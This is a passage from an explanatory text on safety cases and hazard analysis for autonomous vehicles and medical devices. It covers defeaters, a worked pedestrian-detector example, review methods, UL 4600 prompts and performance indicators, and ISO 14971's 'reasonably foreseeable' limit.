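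Taken literally, this would mean that no case could ever pass, because there may always be such doubts. The search for defeaters has the same completeness problem as the search for hazards. It is still worth doing as a second search, because people with a different task may notice something the hazard analysts overlooked.

Some researchers have tried to measure confidence by counting defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes *Baconian probabilities*, written as the number of resolved defeaters, then the total. A case with nine of ten defeaters resolved scores 9|10. If a careful reviewer then raises two more defeaters, the score becomes 9|12, which looks worse although the team now understands its system better. A team that stops looking after three easy defeaters can score 3|3. The method also doesn't define how much resolving one more defeater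 should increase confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby have since argued that no single measurement can capture confidence, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains. They look separately at the positive argument, the defeaters and the residual doubts.

Developers of general-purpose AI models have also begun to use safety cases. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to such models and adds a category called contextual doubt, for uncertainties in the surroundings that the developer doesn't control. One way to manage these uncertainties is to monitor the safety case's assumptions after release.

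### One defeater in the braking car's safety case

Suppose the safety case claims that the detector recognises any pedestrian in the lane from 20 m away. The evidence is 600 runs on a test track, in which the detector recognised every dummy at that distance. A reviewer objects that every dummy was the size of an adult. This is an undercutting defeater, because the test results can be accurate without showing that the detector recognises children.

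The team first tries to rebut the objection. It finds 150 children in its recorded street images, and the detector recognised them all. But nearly all of them were less than 12 m from the camera, so the recordings don't show how well the detector recognises children at 20 m.

The team then borrows child-sized dummies and repeats the track test. The detector does not recognise them until they are 12 m away. At 50 km/h the car needs a little over 16 m to stop on a dry road, so it would hit the child at about 30 km/h. This is direct evidence that the claim is false, so the objection has become a rebutting defeater.

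The team therefore has to change the car. It plans to retrain the detector with more images of children, and until then it limits the speed to 40 km/h, at which the car can stop in about 11 m. The team also changes the claim in the safety case, which is now that the detector recognises pedestrians from 12 m and that this is enough at speeds up to 40 km/h on a dry road.

One doubt remains about crawling toddlers, because the team has no suitable dummy. The team accepts this doubt for now. The safety case records who made this decision and why, and that any report of a missed toddler will reopen the question.

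The objection has also exposed a weakness in the hazard analysis, which didn't list body size among the things that affect detection. The reviewer therefore asks what else is missing. The team writes down the side claim it has been relying on, that its analysis lists every characteristic of pedestrians that matters to the detector. Its only evidence is that qualified people carried out a HAZOP. The reviewer can refute the side claim by mentioning wheelchairs and, after the team has added them, someone bending over a pram.

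Each answer improves the list, but no number of them can show that the list is complete. The team eventually has to accept possible gaps as another residual doubt and decide how it would find out that something was missing.

### Who checks the analysis?

Independent reviewers have little guidance for judging a hazard analysis. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* notes that published standards explain how to perform a hazard analysis but give few criteria for evaluating the result, although systematic methods are more than forty years old. The commission had no explicit guidance of its own for digital safety systems, so its researchers compiled a technical basis for it with the help of nine outside experts.

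They attribute the quality of an analysis to the analysts' competence, the information they have and the technique they use. Competence matters most early in a design, when little is written down and the analysts have to get other people to state their assumptions. To judge completeness, reviewers look for an analysis of all known hazards, including lessons from earlier experience, and for evidence of a systematic approach. Both demands are reasonable, but an analysis can meet them and still omit a hazard that isn't yet known.

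The commission also wants a separate team to validate the analysis. This team must be competent as well as independent, and must bring a different background and perspective. Reviews within one organisation can suffer from groupthink, in which people stop questioning a shared view.

A simpler safeguard is the *hazard log*. Anyone who suspects a hazard can enter it without defending it first, and nobody may delete an entry. This stops a confident colleague from simply dismissing a half-formed idea. If an engineer on the braking team writes "prams?" in the log, someone has to record a reason before closing the entry.

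Reviewers can also work through a checklist. Suokas's research in Finland on omissions led to the QUASA method, which looks for weaknesses in how a team carried out its analysis. In a test published in 1992, several assessors independently reviewed the same safety analysis. The researchers compared the deficiencies the assessors found with incidents and accidents in the same activity, and weighted the deficiencies by their effect on safety. They concluded that QUASA could reveal most of the significant deficiencies. This is encouraging because they tested the review against real events, not just other experts' opinions. However, a new kind of self-driving car has no such history of incidents to compare with.

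Sadeghi's *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries* proposes a framework of 15 tests of how comprehensive, accurate and credible an STPA analysis is. STPA experts welcomed its clear guidance for each step and found some of the additional tests interesting. Sadeghi acknowledges that the framework still needs testing in practice, so nobody has yet measured how many omissions it catches.

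A direct test would take fairly little effort. Someone could delete ten valid entries from a finished STPA and ask reviewers to find the gaps, with and without the framework. If the reviewers restored seven with it and four without it, that would be good evidence that the framework helps, at least with hazards someone has already identified.

Sadeghi also found that researchers don't commonly validate their analyses and that practitioners lack clear guidance on how to do it. The problem doesn't seem limited to one field. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* examined 151 papers published between 2010 and 2019 and found no relationship between how often researchers attempted validation and their industry, country or type of method.

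In March 2025, SAE published a formal standard for carrying out STPA, the *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*. It sets out the steps and the expected documents, and companies can use it to show that they have done an effective STPA. A reviewer can use it to check whether a team skipped a step. But this is again evidence about the process, and a team can follow every step and still leave the remote operator out of its control diagram.

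### Prompts and performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600 (third edition, March 2023), an American safety standard for autonomous products, deals with omissions both before and after release. It requires a safety case and contains long lists of prompts, topics that the safety case must address or, in many cases, give a reason for leaving out.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the standard's principal author, has given several reasons for this approach. Self-driving vehicles differ too much for a standard to prescribe one design or a fixed set of tests. Many companies that build them are also new to safety engineering and could repeat mistakes that others have made. The prompts pass on those lessons as versions of the question "did you think of that?" Koopman doesn't present the lists as complete, and teams still have to look for other hazards themselves.

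A prompt about people who use mobility aids would have helped the braking team immediately. When a team has a shared blind spot, prompts can introduce a topic that no member would have raised.

The usual objection to long lists is that they encourage box-ticking. A busy engineer can write "considered" next to "mobility aids" without testing anything, and a team that has worked through hundreds of prompts may feel that it has finished. UL 4600 counters this by requiring arguments, evidence and independent assessment. How well that works depends on whether the assessor rejects weak answers.

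Assessors may disagree about whether a safety case is weak. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) reports on discussions in ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. One unresolved problem was the lack of objective criteria for accepting a safety case, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same one. Good auditors are also scarce, because the work requires expertise in both safety and data science. Adler and Klaes concede that a checklist requires less reasoning than a safety case and can therefore be faster and cheaper, but this also makes it tempting to apply a checklist mechanically.

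The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) also publishes a list of assurance objectives for autonomous systems, with examples of how to meet each one. Several projects had used the objectives by 2022, but the club didn't yet consider them "proven through use".

After a system is released, UL 4600 relies on *safety performance indicators*. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim or assumption in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, that claim or assumption is probably false, even if nobody has been hurt.

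Adler and Klaes recommend these indicators for dangerous situations that nobody foresaw. One of their examples is a mobile robot in an open work yard. If its engineers don't know about some kind of moving object there, the robot may swerve in a way that is safe for everything except that object. The safety case can't mention the object, but it can include a claim that the object will make false, such as one about how often the robot comes too close to something.

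One assumption for the braking car was that a person standing in the lane is in the camera's view by the time the car is 20 m away. Suppose the safety case allows exceptions in one encounter in 1,000. The fleet logs 20,000 encounters, and in 60 of them the person first comes into view at less than 20 m. That is three in 1,000, too many to be bad luck. The drivers braked in time, so there were no injuries, but the assumption is false. The indicator leads the team to check the recordings and find, before any collision, that delivery vans often hide people standing in the lane.

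An indicator works only if the car can measure the event, and the car may have no record of an object that its detector missed. A second sensor would help. For example, the team could count objects that the radar tracked in the lane but the camera never classified.

The team could also attach an indicator to the hazard analysis itself, counting the incidents per million kilometres whose cause isn't on the hazard list. If such incidents kept happening, that would show the list had serious gaps. The team could also use the statistical methods for unseen events to make a rough forecast from the count.

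The main drawback of indicators is that they reveal a mistake only once the car is among the public, so it makes sense to begin with a few cars, low speeds and an attentive driver. The Adelard template likewise suggests a limited first deployment when a team can't quantify failures of the learned component in advance.

### "Reasonably foreseeable" in medical devices

Rules for medical devices explicitly limit how far the search for hazards must go. The 2019 edition of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of these devices, requires manufacturers to identify known and foreseeable hazards, both in normal use and when something has broken. They must also consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means use that the manufacturer didn't intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. For software that outlines tumours on scans, this would include a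 busy clinician who stops checking the outlines because they are usually right.

ISO 14971 also has a step called completeness of risk control, in which the manufacturer checks that it has considered the risks from every hazardous situation it has identified. This shows completeness only relative to those identified situations. After release, the manufacturer must collect information from production and use and review it for signs of hazards that nobody had recognised. This serves much the same purpose as the indicators in UL 4600, although ISO 14971 doesn't require the manufacturer to link the information to claims in a safety case.

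AAMI 34971, published in 2023, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps that standard's process and adds topics that a manufacturer might otherwise overlook, such as poor or unrepresentative data, bias, users who trust the output too much, and systems that continue to learn. The added topics work much like UL 4600's prompts.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) builds on the same process. In January 2025 draft guidance on device software that uses AI, it asks manufacturers for a risk assessment that covers the danger of users lacking or misunderstanding information. Under separate guidance, which the FDA finalised in December 2024, manufacturers can submit a plan for future changes that describes how they intend to retrain a model and test the new version, and what risks the change could bring. Changes outside the authorised plan may need a new submission. The FDA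 has recommended a full safety case for infusion pumps since 2014.

The limit makes the claim about completeness easier to argue over. A manufacturer only has to show that it found the hazards it could reasonably have foreseen. A reviewer can challenge this with evidence, such as published accidents, complaints about similar devices or the FDA's public database of adverse events. By this standard, the braking team has no excuse for omitting wheelchair users, who are common in cities, but it might be excused for not predicting a pedestrian in an unusual carnival costume.

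Other approaches have similar limits. The Adelard template covers "credible" causes, Bloomfield and Rushby ask about "credible" doubts, and the Overarching Properties for aircraft make an exception for conditions that nobody knows about. Someone has to judge what falls within each limit. A team under time pressure may treat too few problems as foreseeable, though almost anything can seem obvious after an accident.

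A limit based on foreseeability also requires the least analysis for the devices people know least about. A new type of device has few past incidents, so its manufacturer can reasonably foresee less than the manufacturer of an established device such as an infusion pump. The duty to keep collecting information partly makes up for this. Once a hospital's report of a new kind of failure is public, other manufacturers can no longer call that failure unforeseeable.
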